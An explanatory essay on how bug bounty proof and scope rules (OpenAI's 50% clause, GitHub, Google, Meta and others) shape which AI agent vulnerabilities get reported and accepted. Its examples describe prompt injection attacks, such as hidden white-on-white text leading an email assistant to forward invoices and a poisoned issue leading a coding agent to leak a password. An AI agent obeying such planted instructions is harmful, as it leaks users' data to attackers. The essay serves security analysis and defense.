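# How Proof-of-Exploit Requirements Shape Which Agent Vulnerabilities Get Found

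## Exploits, bug bounties and AI agents: the background

In a bug bounty program, an organisation pays outsiders for reports of security flaws in its products. Many programs have a proof requirement, meaning they accept a report only if it includes a demonstration that their own staff can repeat. This is a modest requirement for most ordinary software, because the same input usually produces the same result. Programs now also receive reports about AI agents, which are AI models that act through tools such as a browser, an email account or a code runner. An agent vulnerability is a weakness that leads an agent to do harm, with or without an attacker's prompting. Because an agent may respond differently to identical input, a vulnerability may appear in one test and not in the next.

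In a prompt injection attack, an agent reads text that an attacker has planted and obeys it as an instruction. For example, an attacker might send the user of an email assistant a message containing an instruction, in white type on a white background, to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant sometimes forwards the invoice. If a researcher tries the attack forty times, each time from a fresh start, and the assistant forwards the invoice six times, the success rate is 15%.

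Her report could go to either of two programs. Program A requires a demonstration that works on demand. A staff member follows her steps three times, gets three harmless summaries (about a 61% chance), and closes the report. Program B asks for a measured success rate and the conditions under which she measured it. Its staff run the attack forty times, get a similar rate, and pay her. An attacker who used the same flaw on ten thousand customers, each with an invoice that could be stolen, could expect to collect about fifteen hundred invoices.

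### From discovery to payment

The terms "vulnerability", "exploit" and "proof of concept" come from ordinary software. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025) tests AI agents using real bounty reports. One report concerned Lunary, a platform for AI developers, whose code for deleting a project did not check whether the user had any right to that project. The missing check is the vulnerability. An exploit is an attack that uses a vulnerability to cause a real effect, in this case logging in as one user and deleting another user's project. A proof of concept is code, input or a list of steps that shows the vulnerability exists, and it may not be a full exploit.

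Zhang and colleagues also wrote a checker for the Lunary exploit that looks in the database to see whether the project is gone. An exploit passes their test if it works on the vulnerable version and fails on the repaired one. For Lunary, one run on each version is enough. The attack on the email assistant failed 85% of the time even before the repair, so one failure afterward is little evidence that the repair stopped it.

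According to Zhang and colleagues, a typical report has a title, details of the vulnerability and steps to reproduce it. The steps are often incomplete, and the correspondence that follows can last weeks or months. Triage sorts incoming reports into accepted, rejected and needing more information. HackerOne hosts programs for other organisations, and its automated system usually makes the first pass within 5 to 15 minutes. According to HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works*, that system can request more information or close a report without a human analyst. Analysts handle the remaining reports, write clear steps to reproduce the vulnerability, and suggest a severity and an award. The client may then test again. GitLab's *HackerOne Process* tells GitLab staff to "trust but verify" HackerOne's validation and to keep a dedicated workspace for reproducing reports.

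Severity is a grade for how bad the flaw is, often a score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard. It affects the payment but seldom determines it alone. According to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), Google also sorts bugs into tiers by the importance of the system under attack, publishes a maximum reward for each kind, and leaves the final sum to reviewers, who weigh how exploitable the flaw is and how good the report is. Scope is the list of products and kinds of flaw that the program will consider.

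HackerOne (2026) based its latest yearly research report on 92,194 valid vulnerability reports and $89.1 million in bounties. It found that valid reports of AI vulnerabilities had grown 222% in two years. The security leaders it surveyed said that validating one critical finding takes 30 hours on average.

### Why an agent acts differently on the same input

A language model writes its output one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. Lowering a setting called temperature reduces the randomness, and at temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token.

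In practice, that does not make the output repeatable, though it should. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where the model scores "eggs" at 0.500 and "butter" at 0.499. Servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and a different batch can shift the arithmetic slightly, enough to put "butter" ahead of "eggs" and change the recipe. In the tests reported in *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the small model gpt-4o-mini gave distinct outputs about a quarter of the time on identical prompts with deterministic settings. That figure measures differences in wording, and many of those outputs may have meant the same thing.

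Small differences between runs are less likely to be harmless in an agent, because each step becomes the input to the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 software repair tasks. Runs of the same agent on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to different strategies, and scores varied from run to run even at temperature zero. One agent, at its ordinary temperature, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5), and 15.5% on all five (pass^5). These were open-weight models from 2025 repairing code, so the figures do not carry over to attacks on current agents. They do show that there can be a large gap between what an agent can do at least once and what it does every time.

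The agent's surroundings vary too. A web page may change between visits, a search tool may return new results, or a failed call may trigger a retry. In the invoice case, ten new messages may have pushed the hostile one down the inbox. Some agents keep a memory across sessions, so a researcher who has attacked one account thirty times may no longer be testing the same agent. The company that serves the model can also replace it. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) lists silent model updates, batching, and changes to the low-level code that runs the model among the reasons why commercial models are not guaranteed to produce identical output.

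When a model's outputs vary randomly, repeating an exploit gives a better estimate of its success rate. But if the company silently replaces the model, more attempts can't measure the exploit's success rate on the old version. An exploit report that was accurate in March may fail to reproduce in April solely because the model changed.

### Replay and re-run

Staff who want to repeat what a reporter saw can either replay the recorded episode or re-run it. A replay uses the same inputs, tool responses and, where possible, model outputs. A re-run is a fresh attempt from the same starting point, in which the model may act differently. The protocol in *PACE* (2026), a research system for controlling what agents may do, uses stored model outputs for replays and labels any test that calls the model again a "non-deterministic replication".

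Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, built a recorder of this sort. In one of their six test incidents, a customer asks for a trade of about $1,000, but the agent's tool reads the amount as a number of shares and sells 1,000 shares for about $190,000. A full replay feeds back every recorded output without calling the model, and the replay was identical in all 20 repetitions. Developers can then add a guard to the trading tool and check that it would have stopped that sale. Chawla and Koul simulated the model's side of these incidents, so the result is evidence that the recorder works, but it doesn't show how well the recorder would capture a live commercial model.

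Replaying an agent's recorded code does not always reproduce the original result. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed the code from 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Under the settings they reconstructed, 42 of the 71 matched the original in printed output, database changes and test verdict. Also resetting the random-number generator before every step raised that to 68. Of the 29 mismatches under the first settings, 25 came from differences in the text about when login tokens expire, and in 24 of those the database and the verdict still agreed with the original. The other four ended with different data. A triager who required a character-for-character match would have rejected many genuine failures because the expiry times differed.

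A faithful replay of an honest recording shows that an episode happened, but not how often such episodes happen. A doctored log replays as smoothly as a true one, so a program does well to check the recording against its own server records. Liu and Lu say that their own repetitions do not estimate a probability of failure. Only re-runs can do that. The researcher's six in forty comes from re-runs. Program A's three harmless summaries are also re-runs, but three are too few to distinguish a rate of 15% from zero.

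*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Tencent, makes a related distinction by sorting weaknesses according to the evidence that reveals them. Some match a known pattern, such as an outdated version number. Others emerge from reading the code, only from interacting with the running system, or only from the combined results of many trials. The report places the hijacking of agents under interaction, and a model's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) under many trials. The invoice attack belongs under both, because one recorded episode proves that the assistant can leak an invoice, but it takes repeated trials to learn how often it does.

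### Where a proof requirement selects

The effect of proof-of-exploit requirements is visible when reports are rejected at triage. Under HackerOne's *Report States*, a report is closed as "Not Applicable" when it "doesn't contain a valid reproducible issue" and has no demonstrated security implications. In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 9,942 disclosed HackerOne reports, 1,400 of them invalid, and sorted the reasons for rejection in one common category of flaw. Their taxonomy groups unreproducible problems with known bugs and false positives, so it doesn't show how many of the unreproducible reports described real problems.

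Other reports are never submitted. GitHub's *Raising the bar* advises newcomers to "invest in a working proof of concept before submitting", and those who try and fail to get one working presumably don't report what they found. HackerOne's reputation system also discourages uncertain reports, adding 7 points to a reporter's score for a resolved report and subtracting 5 for a "Not Applicable" one. If those were the only outcomes, a reporter who cared only about points would benefit from submitting when the chance of acceptance exceeded 5 in 12, or about 42%. The invoice attack has roughly a 39% chance of working at least once in three tries, so its finder would do slightly better not to report it. In practice the risk is smaller, because an analyst may ask for more information first, and the reporter loses no points if the report then lapses.

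No one knows how many reports go unsent because of a proof requirement. In HackerOne's *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021), half of the hackers surveyed had at some time chosen not to disclose a bug. The listed reasons were the lack of a reporting channel, an unresponsive company and the absence of a bounty. They did not include proof requirements, so the survey shows that withholding bugs was common but gives little evidence about whether proof requirements contribute to it.

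Proof requirements may have their largest effect even earlier, when researchers decide what to look for. In July 2024 Google raised its top reward for bugs in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues found that reports of such bugs then rose by about three a month, with a larger share coming from researchers already in the program. They are cautious about saying the increase in rewards caused these changes, and Google did not change the proof it required. But a proof requirement also affects how much researchers are likely to earn for their time, so those who know that a flaw with a 15% success rate will earn nothing have good reason to work on something else.

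Reports of a vulnerability can rise sharply just because researchers start paying attention to it. HTTP request smuggling is an old technique that exploits differences in how servers determine where one web request ends and the next begins. HackerOne had no reports of it before 2017 and 127 in 2018. After the researcher James Kettle published new ways to use it in 2019, the count rose to 438 that year and 848 the next. The systems themselves are unlikely to have deteriorated that quickly.

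### Proof rules, scope rules and bias

A proof rule sets what evidence a report needs, while a scope rule sets what kind of flaw counts. Staff often apply both in the same review. At the bounty platform Intigriti, for example, the triage team reproduces the vulnerability and confirms that it fits the program's scope (*Submission lifecycle*). OpenAI (2026) announced both kinds of rule together, requiring third-party prompt injections to be reproducible at least 50% of the time and placing jailbreaks out of scope. For other harmful actions by its agents, OpenAI requires "plausible and material harm" but sets no minimum success rate.

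Proof requirements and scope limits are easy to confuse from outside because both leave the same gap in the findings. Suppose a program has never accepted a report of an agent that grows careless about sharing files over several weeks of use. Perhaps no reporter could demonstrate the problem on demand, or perhaps the program does not cover it. A looser proof rule would help only in the first case. Zheng and colleagues describe a report of a website that revealed an internal file path. The issue was real, but the reviewer closed the report because the site was outside the program's scope, so better evidence would not have changed the outcome.

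The question is how far proof requirements bias the set of agent vulnerabilities that programs find. Bias here means that real flaws of equal harm have unequal chances of being found and accepted. Rejecting false reports is the purpose of the requirement and does not count as bias. Paying less for an unreliable attack is not bias either, other things being equal, because an attack that works less often does less harm. But attacks often differ in other ways, such as how many inboxes they can reach. An attack with a 15% success rate that can reach ten thousand inboxes should yield 1,500 invoices, while one with a 90% rate that can reach a thousand should yield 900. A program that accepts only the second attack rejects the more harmful one.

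Equal harm is hard to establish in practice. Zheng and colleagues matched 259 pairs of closely similar reports that had different outcomes, and in 155 of them the reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome. In one pair, both reports described clickjacking, a trick that gets users to click on something they cannot see. Palo Alto Software accepted the report from someone with 8,342 reputation points, while Kubernetes marked the report from someone with 44 points as merely informative. Although this looks like favouritism, the harm may well have differed, because the reports concerned different websites and the Kubernetes reviewer's stated reason was that no sensitive change was possible there.

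A further difficulty is that a program's triage log can understate the advantage of flaws that work every time over equally harmful flaws that work only sometimes. For a flaw to become an accepted finding, someone must look for it and find it, the finder must report it, and triage must accept the report. Suppose, in an invented example, that the chances of these three steps are 50%, 80% and 90% for the reliable flaw and 20%, 50% and 40% for the intermittent one. Multiplying them gives overall chances of 36% and 4%, a ninefold difference. The log records only the last step, where the difference is just over twofold, and most of the gap arises before anyone at the program opens a report.

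## What programs accept as proof of an agent vulnerability

A researcher who finds a flaw that works only sometimes can't see a program's triage log, but she can read its published rules, which may determine whether she reports the flaw at all. These rules often mix proof and scope requirements in the same sentence. Better evidence about the same flaw can change the outcome only under a proof requirement, which is one way to tell the two apart.

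### OpenAI's 50% clause

OpenAI runs two public bounty programs. The older Security program accepts reports of conventional flaws, such as a way to see data without permission. The Safety program, opened to the public in March 2026, accepts reports of abuse and safety risks that may not qualify as security vulnerabilities. Staff can move reports between the programs. The Safety program covers third-party prompt injection when an attacker's text can "reliably hijack a victim's agent" into doing harm or leaking private data. To qualify, the attack must work at least half the time.

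The clause is partly a proof rule, since a reporter who has only a screenshot can strengthen her case by running the attack again. But it also limits scope, because it excludes every prompt injection that succeeds less than half the time, however precisely that rate is measured. If she ran the invoice attack four thousand times and measured its 15% success rate to within about one percentage point, her report would still fall short.

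The announcement does not say how to measure the success rate. It gives no number of attempts, so two successes in four would meet the requirement as well as two hundred in four hundred. It also does not specify the user's request. An attack might succeed 15% of the time when the user asks for a summary of the inbox and 60% of the time when the user asks the assistant to deal with unpaid invoices. A reporter who may choose the request can use the one that gives the higher rate.

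OpenAI's fuller program page seems more lenient. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an undated essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the page as saying that issues must be "consistently reproducible" but that OpenAI may "accept partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact". The researcher has to show that the result is not "a one-off fluke". Six successes in forty fresh attempts would show this for the invoice attack, but its finder would also have to argue that stolen invoices count as high impact. Her report could therefore be accepted under the program page even though it fails under the announcement. The two texts are hard to reconcile for any attack that succeeds less than 50% of the time, unless OpenAI treats the program page as an exception to the announcement.

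The essay calls the 50% figure "far too high of a burden" because some vulnerabilities can do substantial damage even if they reproduce in only one scenario. At the time of writing, the program page listed six rewarded vulnerabilities since July 2025 and a recent average payout of $250, the minimum. The essay's favored explanation for these low figures is that OpenAI's systems were already mostly robust, though it also suggests that too few people knew of the program or that OpenAI was judging reports narrowly to save money. Six rewards are not enough to show which explanation is right. The count also starts before the public launch, and without the number of rejected reports, there is no way to tell how many attacks the 50% clause excluded.

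For other harmful actions by its agents, OpenAI requires "plausible and material harm", which combines a scope limit with a proof requirement. "Material" excludes trivial harm, however well the reporter documents it, and "plausible" requires only light proof. A separate clause covers agents that perform disallowed actions on OpenAI's own website "at scale", which also limits scope because a single action would not qualify.

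The rules are oddly stricter about leaks caused by attackers than about accidental ones. Suppose the email assistant misreads an ordinary request and sends an invoice to a stranger once in fifty sessions. Because no attacker is involved, the harm only has to be plausible and material for the report to qualify. If a hostile email causes the same leak at the same rate, the report fails the 50% test. Arguably, accidental leaks should face the stricter test, since an attacker can send the email to thousands of people and choose what to steal, while a misreading happens at random. OpenAI may worry that anyone who tries hundreds of injections will eventually succeed by chance, but the announcement doesn't explain the difference.

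OpenAI may also reward flaws outside its listed categories if they open a direct path to user harm and come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This rule excludes flaws that nobody knows how to fix in discrete steps. Proposed fixes also affect the size of the reward. Arghire reported in the trade publication SecurityWeek that researchers could earn up to $7,500 for high-severity issues that are consistently reproducible and come with clear recommendations for mitigating them. A reliable attack is therefore more likely to be accepted and to earn a larger reward.

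The 50% clause appears unchanged since March. OpenAI raised rewards in the Security program in November 2026, but *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions no change to the Safety program's threshold. The Security program now multiplies the base reward for high-quality reports. OpenAI says a reliable proof of concept helps engineers isolate the bug, see when an attacker can exploit it and judge its impact. That is a good reason to pay extra for reliability, but it does not by itself justify rejecting everything less reliable.

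### GitHub's two rules

GitHub's 2026 rules require "a working proof of concept with demonstrated security impact" but no particular success rate. GitHub considers a report incomplete if it claims a flaw "could lead to" some harm without showing that it does. The reporter must cross a security boundary and check the finding before submitting it, whether it came from a person, a scanner or an AI model. The report should be short, with steps to reproduce the problem, supporting evidence such as screenshots or terminal output, and a statement of what an attacker could achieve.

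Read literally, GitHub's proof requirement might be met by one success with good logs, since a single stolen file demonstrates impact. But GitHub also asks for clear steps to reproduce, and the rules don't cover what a triager should do when those steps work on the reporter's machine and then fail three times in a row. It is therefore unclear whether an intermittent attack qualifies.

For agents, GitHub's other rule may matter more. Under what GitHub calls shared responsibility, users are responsible for deciding which repositories (project folders), issues (posted bug reports and requests) and code they trust. GitHub's examples of what falls on the user include "prompt injection via content the user chose to feed to an AI tool". Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to look at an issue posted by a stranger, and hidden text in the issue makes the agent send the stranger the developer's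 password. Even if the attack worked every time and the reporter had a flawless recording, the report would generally be out of scope, because the developer chose to have the agent read the issue.

GitHub wants reports of attacks that bypass a real security control and affect users who have not actively trusted malicious content, so eligibility depends largely on what counts as choosing to trust it. An attack on an agent that reads every new issue automatically might qualify. The case is harder when a developer has told the agent to "fix the open issues", because the developer chose the task but may never have seen the malicious issue.

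GitHub has a reasonable argument for its position. It hosts over 600 million repositories and can't vouch for them all, though it does scan for malicious content. Someone who downloads and runs a stranger's code takes a known risk, and can inspect the code first. This argument is weaker for agents, because people often use them to avoid reading the material themselves. Even a careful reader may miss a hostile instruction in white type on a white background.

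As a middle outcome between acceptance and rejection, GitHub gives merchandise instead of money for reports that show no significant security impact but still lead to a change in the code or documentation. The weakness gets fixed, but few people will spend a week investigating an intermittent flaw for that reward.

GitHub tightened its rules after a sharp rise in reports that showed no real impact, and by July 2026 it had separate public and private bounty schemes (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Google went further and stopped accepting any reports of product vulnerabilities through its program for open-source software (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

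### Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta

In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced a separate program for Google's AI products. It covers problems in which interaction with a language model or similar system is integral to the flaw. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, anyone submitting a report must verify it and demonstrate a clear, in-scope threat in plain language.

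Google probably pays for the effect of a prompt injection rather than the technique, which would explain why accounts of its program seem to disagree. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injection as out of scope, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues. Two Google employees, Kotheimer and Di Bartolo, include data theft and "rogue actions" caused by indirect prompt injection, the type used in the invoice attack, in the program's coverage in *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*. Getting an assistant to obey a planted sentence would then earn nothing by itself. Getting it to alter a victim's account or data can earn a base reward of up to $20,000 in a flagship product, and getting it to leak sensitive data can earn up to $15,000.

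*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025), a survey of AI companies' disclosure policies up to August 2025, quotes some of Meta's and Microsoft's terms. Meta ruled out AI issues that "cannot consistently be reproduced", without giving a number. "Consistently" could mean nine times in ten or just more than once, so a cautious reporter might hold back an attack that Meta would have accepted. Microsoft described one class of flaw, adversarial perturbation, as inputs that cause "a deterministic, but highly unexpected output". Read strictly, "deterministic" would be a harder test than OpenAI's 50%, though Microsoft applied it only to that class.

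Anthropic's best-known bounty covers jailbreaks, not agents. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, it pays up to $35,000 for a new technique that gets the company's models to answer a predetermined set of harmful biology questions. The table compares these rules. A dash means the sources named in the row give no such term.

| Program | Evidence demanded | Success rate | Number of attempts | Impact | Exclusions |
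|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety program (OpenAI) | A repeatable attack for third-party prompt injection; signs of harm for other agent actions | At least 50% for third-party prompt injection | — | Harmful action or data leak; otherwise "plausible and material harm" | Jailbreaks; content-policy bypasses without demonstrable impact |
| GitHub (GitHub) | Working proof of concept that the reporter has validated | — | — | Shown, not just described | Prompt injection through content the user chose to supply |
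| Google AI program (Infosecurity Magazine; SecurityWeek) | Report that the reporter has verified, with a clear threat | — | — | For example, changed account data or leaked sensitive data | Jailbreaks, alignment issues, prompt injection as such |
| Microsoft, to August 2025 (Piao and colleagues) | For adversarial perturbation, an input with a "deterministic" unexpected output | — | — | Separate severity scale for AI flaws | — |
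| Anthropic jailbreak bounty (*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*) | Answers to a predetermined set of harmful questions | — | — | Detailed harmful information across many queries | — |
| Meta, to August 2025 (Piao and colleagues) | Consistent reproduction | "Consistently", with no figure | — | Deductions from the reward, for example for limited internal access | Issues that "cannot consistently be reproduced" |

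OpenAI's threshold is the only numerical one in the table, and the column for attempts is empty. A reporter can't tell from these terms how many times to run an attack, and two triagers at the same company could reasonably treat the same attack differently.

HackerOne's guide for client programs, *AI Bug Bounty*, doesn't set a required success rate either, but several of its suggestions would make an intermittent flaw easier to check. It recommends freezing non-critical updates during testing so that the reporter and triager face the same system. It also recommends a testable scope statement, such as "should not access data belonging to other users". For safety problems, it proposes "flags", fixed payments for reaching a named result by any method. A program might pay $250 for a prompt that makes the system generate an image containing blood. The triager then has to confirm the result and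 can worry less about which of many prompts produced it.

### The policies of 264 AI vendors

The large companies are atypical. Piao and colleagues took product lists in nine AI categories from the market analyst Gartner and removed duplicates, which left 264 companies. To find each company's policy, they checked bounty platforms, the standard files that websites use to publish security contacts, and web search results. They found no reporting channel at 96 companies (36%). The other 168 had at least a contact address, and 40% of all 264 ran a bounty program that paid.

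Only 48 of the companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities. From those 48 policies the researchers extracted 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two of them independently coded a random 100 passages as a check and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They then counted how often the policies placed each type of flaw in or out of scope. These are some of the counts:

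| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

Data access and authorization flaws are familiar from ordinary software, and every policy that mentioned them accepted them. Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of 14 mentions, jailbreaking in 3 of 11, and hallucination in 1 of 7. Piao and colleagues point out that policies tend to accept an AI flaw when they describe it by the security goal it violates, and exclude it more often when they describe it as a jailbreak or by a consequence such as harmful output. The invoice attack fits two rows of the table because it is a prompt injection that gives an outsider access to a customer's data.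 Its finder would probably do better to lead with the stolen data, since policies accept data access flaws more consistently than prompt injection.

These counts describe a small and unusual group, with only 14 mentions of prompt injection in a sample of 264 companies. Companies may also accept reports of flaws that their policies don't mention. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent, although its policy did not mention AI vulnerabilities. HackerOne and its competitor Bugcrowd have also added AI categories to their report classification systems, so researchers can file under them even when a client's policy doesn't mention AI. Some of the findings are also out of date. Piao and colleagues placed OpenAI among companies that sent AI issues to an unpaid side channel, but that stopped being true of many agent flaws when the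 Safety program opened.

The survey also counted the reasons companies gave for exclusions. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behavior was expected, five cited a lack of reproducibility, four said the risk was low, and two said they could not patch the problem. Only reproducibility clearly concerns proof. Expected behavior, low risk and inability to patch concern scope. Lack of demonstrable impact could concern either, because a flaw may have no impact or the reporter may have failed to show it. For example, Asana, which makes project-management software, excluded bugs with "no measurable security impact", which could mean either.

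At most half of these 26 reasons are about evidence. The survey counted policies, not reports, so it doesn't show how many agent vulnerabilities proof requirements shut out. A single reproducibility clause at a company with a billion users could exclude more reports than a dozen scope clauses at small firms.

A reliable demonstration can also get a program to consider a kind of flaw it normally excludes. Piao and colleagues identified nine companies that actively encourage AI reports, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic. Even these companies exclude some kinds of AI flaw, but five make exceptions for demonstrable harm and four for issues that are reproducible or come with a strong proof of concept. An intermittent flaw of an excluded kind can't be demonstrated reliably, so it is at a disadvantage even where the policy sets no threshold for in-scope flaws.

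### Why vendors want a fix and a check

Companies defend these limits mainly on two grounds: a bounty should pay for something they can fix, and staff must be able to check the claim. OpenAI gave the first reason when it excluded model safety issues from its original bounty program in 2023. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes its explanation that such issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The 2026 program's request for discrete remediation steps follows the same reasoning. Google gave a similar reason for rejecting jailbreaks, writing that fully mitigating them "may be completely infeasible", and added that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session.

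An engineer can fix a missing permission check in an afternoon, but a language model that obeys instructions planted in the text it reads may need new training, and even then may only obey them less often. If a company pays for every new wording that gets past the model, it could keep paying without ever fixing the flaw.

But a company can often fix the product without fixing the model. It could make the email assistant ask for confirmation before sending an attachment to a new address. The model would still sometimes obey the hostile message, but the user would have a chance to stop the theft. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* accept this kind of repair, noting that abuse risks are "often inherent to product features" and that such features need protections against exploitation at scale, which may be better than switching them off. On that view, the lack of a direct fix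 is a poor reason to exclude an agent's harmful actions, though a better one to exclude a chatbot's false statements, where there may be no separate action to block. The agent that grows careless over several weeks about sharing files is a harder case, because the person who finds the problem may have no single step to recommend.

The other reason for excluding these reports is that they are hard to check. Amazon excluded some AI output problems because it saw "no clear application security impact" for its staff to verify. Google sends complaints about content to the feedback button inside each product. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that the button records the model version and the user's context, which the safety teams need to diagnose the problem. This makes sense for diagnosis, since a pasted conversation lacks most of that information. But a researcher who spends a month documenting a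 pattern of bad output uses the same channel as someone annoyed by one answer, and Google's bounty does not pay for either report.

Jailbreaks can be checked, however, if a program fixes the questions in advance. Anthropic's bounty does this, and so does a private OpenAI program that offers $25,000 for a single jailbreak that gets through five biology questions. Both programs accept only approved applicants and require them to sign a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public Safety program but pays far more for one in private than the $7,500 that Arghire gives as the public maximum. The underlying weakness may be the same in both cases, but in the private program staff have written down beforehand what counts as success.

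## What a proof requirement does for triage

The need for staff to check each claim has become more pressing as AI has made reports easy to write. Elastic, which makes search and security software, received over 1,390 reports through HackerOne in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 together. According to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report, reading it, judging whether the behavior is really a flaw, scoring its severity and often building a test environment. At that rate, the half-year's reports would take 695 to 1,390 hours, roughly what one full-time engineer works in six months. Analysts spend most of their time on reports that Elastic closes as "informative" or "not applicable".

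A good demonstration can greatly shorten this work. In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a memory flaw in curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. A malicious server could use it to run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file to that server. Her report included a Docker image, which packages software with the environment it needs, so that the curl team could reproduce the problem. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, writes on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that the team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

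The attack would rarely work outside that image. It needs an upload of about the right size and a particular pattern of memory use, which differs between versions of Linux. Stenberg expects most attempts to only crash the program. But a reporter who can package the whole environment can make an unreliable attack repeatable. Someone who finds the invoice attack usually can't do this, because the assistant's maker runs the model on its own servers.

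Stenberg advises reporters to include a reproducer, ideally a script that the team can build and run. If they don't, the team has to write one, because it needs a test case for the fix. A proof requirement therefore moves work from a few maintainers to a much larger group of reporters.

### Elastic's pipeline

Elastic now uses AI for the first pass of triage. HackerOne's AI filters the reports, and those it marks for validation go to Anthropic's Claude, which assesses them in eight stages without running any code. In the most important stage, Claude assesses who would realistically carry out the attack, what access that person already has, and whether the flaw would give them anything more. A second AI reviewer scores the report before seeing the first assessment. If the two assessments fundamentally differ, an engineer takes over.

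Elastic rejects about 70% of reports at this analysis stage, so much of the reduction in work comes before anyone tries a demonstration. Some of these reports may contain demonstrations that work. For example, several Elastic features fetch data from other servers by design. Showing one of them doing so demonstrates a vulnerability only if the request gets past a security control or comes from someone who shouldn't be able to make it.

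If the analysis recommends reproduction, a second machine builds a copy of the affected product and runs the reporter's steps. About half of these attempts confirm the finding. In the rest, either the steps fail, often because the reporter tested an old version, or the behavior turns out to be normal for the reporter's settings. Elastic gives two figures for how many reports reach this stage. In its cost table, it gives about 30% of reports, but in its text it gives about 40% of those that pass analysis, which would be about 12% of the total if 30% pass. Confirmed findings would then make up roughly 6% to 15% of all reports.

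The analysis costs $0.50 to $1.15 per report and reproduction adds $0.80 to $4.90, far less than an hour of a senior engineer's time. Elastic says reproduction turns an analyst's ambiguous judgment into "a concrete yes-or-no answer". That is true of most ordinary software flaws, but a single run of the invoice attack would give the wrong answer 85% of the time.

More runs would help, but Elastic's test container stops after five minutes. If each attempt on the email assistant took a minute, there would be time for five attempts, with a 56% chance of seeing at least one theft. The container also has no internet access, so an agent that depended on a model hosted elsewhere couldn't run. These limits are sensible for running strangers' code against Elastic's own products, but a program that applied them to agents would reject many genuine reports.

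Prompt injection reports are also difficult to triage because the evidence is itself an attack on an AI that reads it. A report of the invoice attack has to include the hostile email or a close description of it. Elastic considers instructions planted in a report the most likely way to attack its pipeline. To limit the damage, it prevents the triage agent from acting outside the system and has a person make the final decision on every report.

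Elastic's main result is that its system agreed with human decisions on 85% of 764 old reports. Elastic doesn't say how many of those reports its engineers had accepted, and if they had rejected most of them, 85% is less impressive than it sounds. At curl, where about 15% of reports turn out to be vulnerabilities, a tool that rejected everything would also be right about 85% of the time. In an earlier sample of 300 reports, five rounds of adjustment raised the precision of Elastic's system from 52% to 68%. If precision has its usual meaning here, engineers had turned down about a third of the reports that the system favored after those adjustments.

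Without product-specific rules, AI triage seems to err toward acceptance. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-5 judge HackerOne reports from their text alone, and it identified only 28% of the invalid ones. For one category of flaw, they then gave it similar past reports, with the reasons for any rejections. It identified 86% of the invalid reports, but human reviewers had accepted 41% of the reports it marked invalid. GPT-5 is an old model, and newer ones may do better. But a report's text often omits information a reviewer needs, and a demonstration can supply some of it.

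### What curl, Google and Apple did

The curl project closed its bounty after a flood of false AI-written reports. While the bounty was still running, Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se that each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for 30 minutes to three hours each, or between 1.5 and 12 hours of work in total. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026 and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, then returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards. In February, the project was receiving substantially fewer reports, according to daniel.haxx.se's *curl security moves again* (2026).

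Reports soon resumed, and they were much better. By April they were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and the share the team confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15% or 16%, at least as high as before the flood (daniel.haxx.se, *High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). Nearly all the reports involved AI.

The end of payments and a change in tools may each explain part of the improvement. The volume of reports fell just after the payments stopped, and Martin (2026), in *Google stopped paying for tails*, a post for the security company Xint, writes that "most of the junk left" with the money. Stenberg suspected that the move to GitHub had also contributed to the fall. The better reports came later, which fits his explanation of the improvement. When someone asked him what had caused it, he replied under his username, bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

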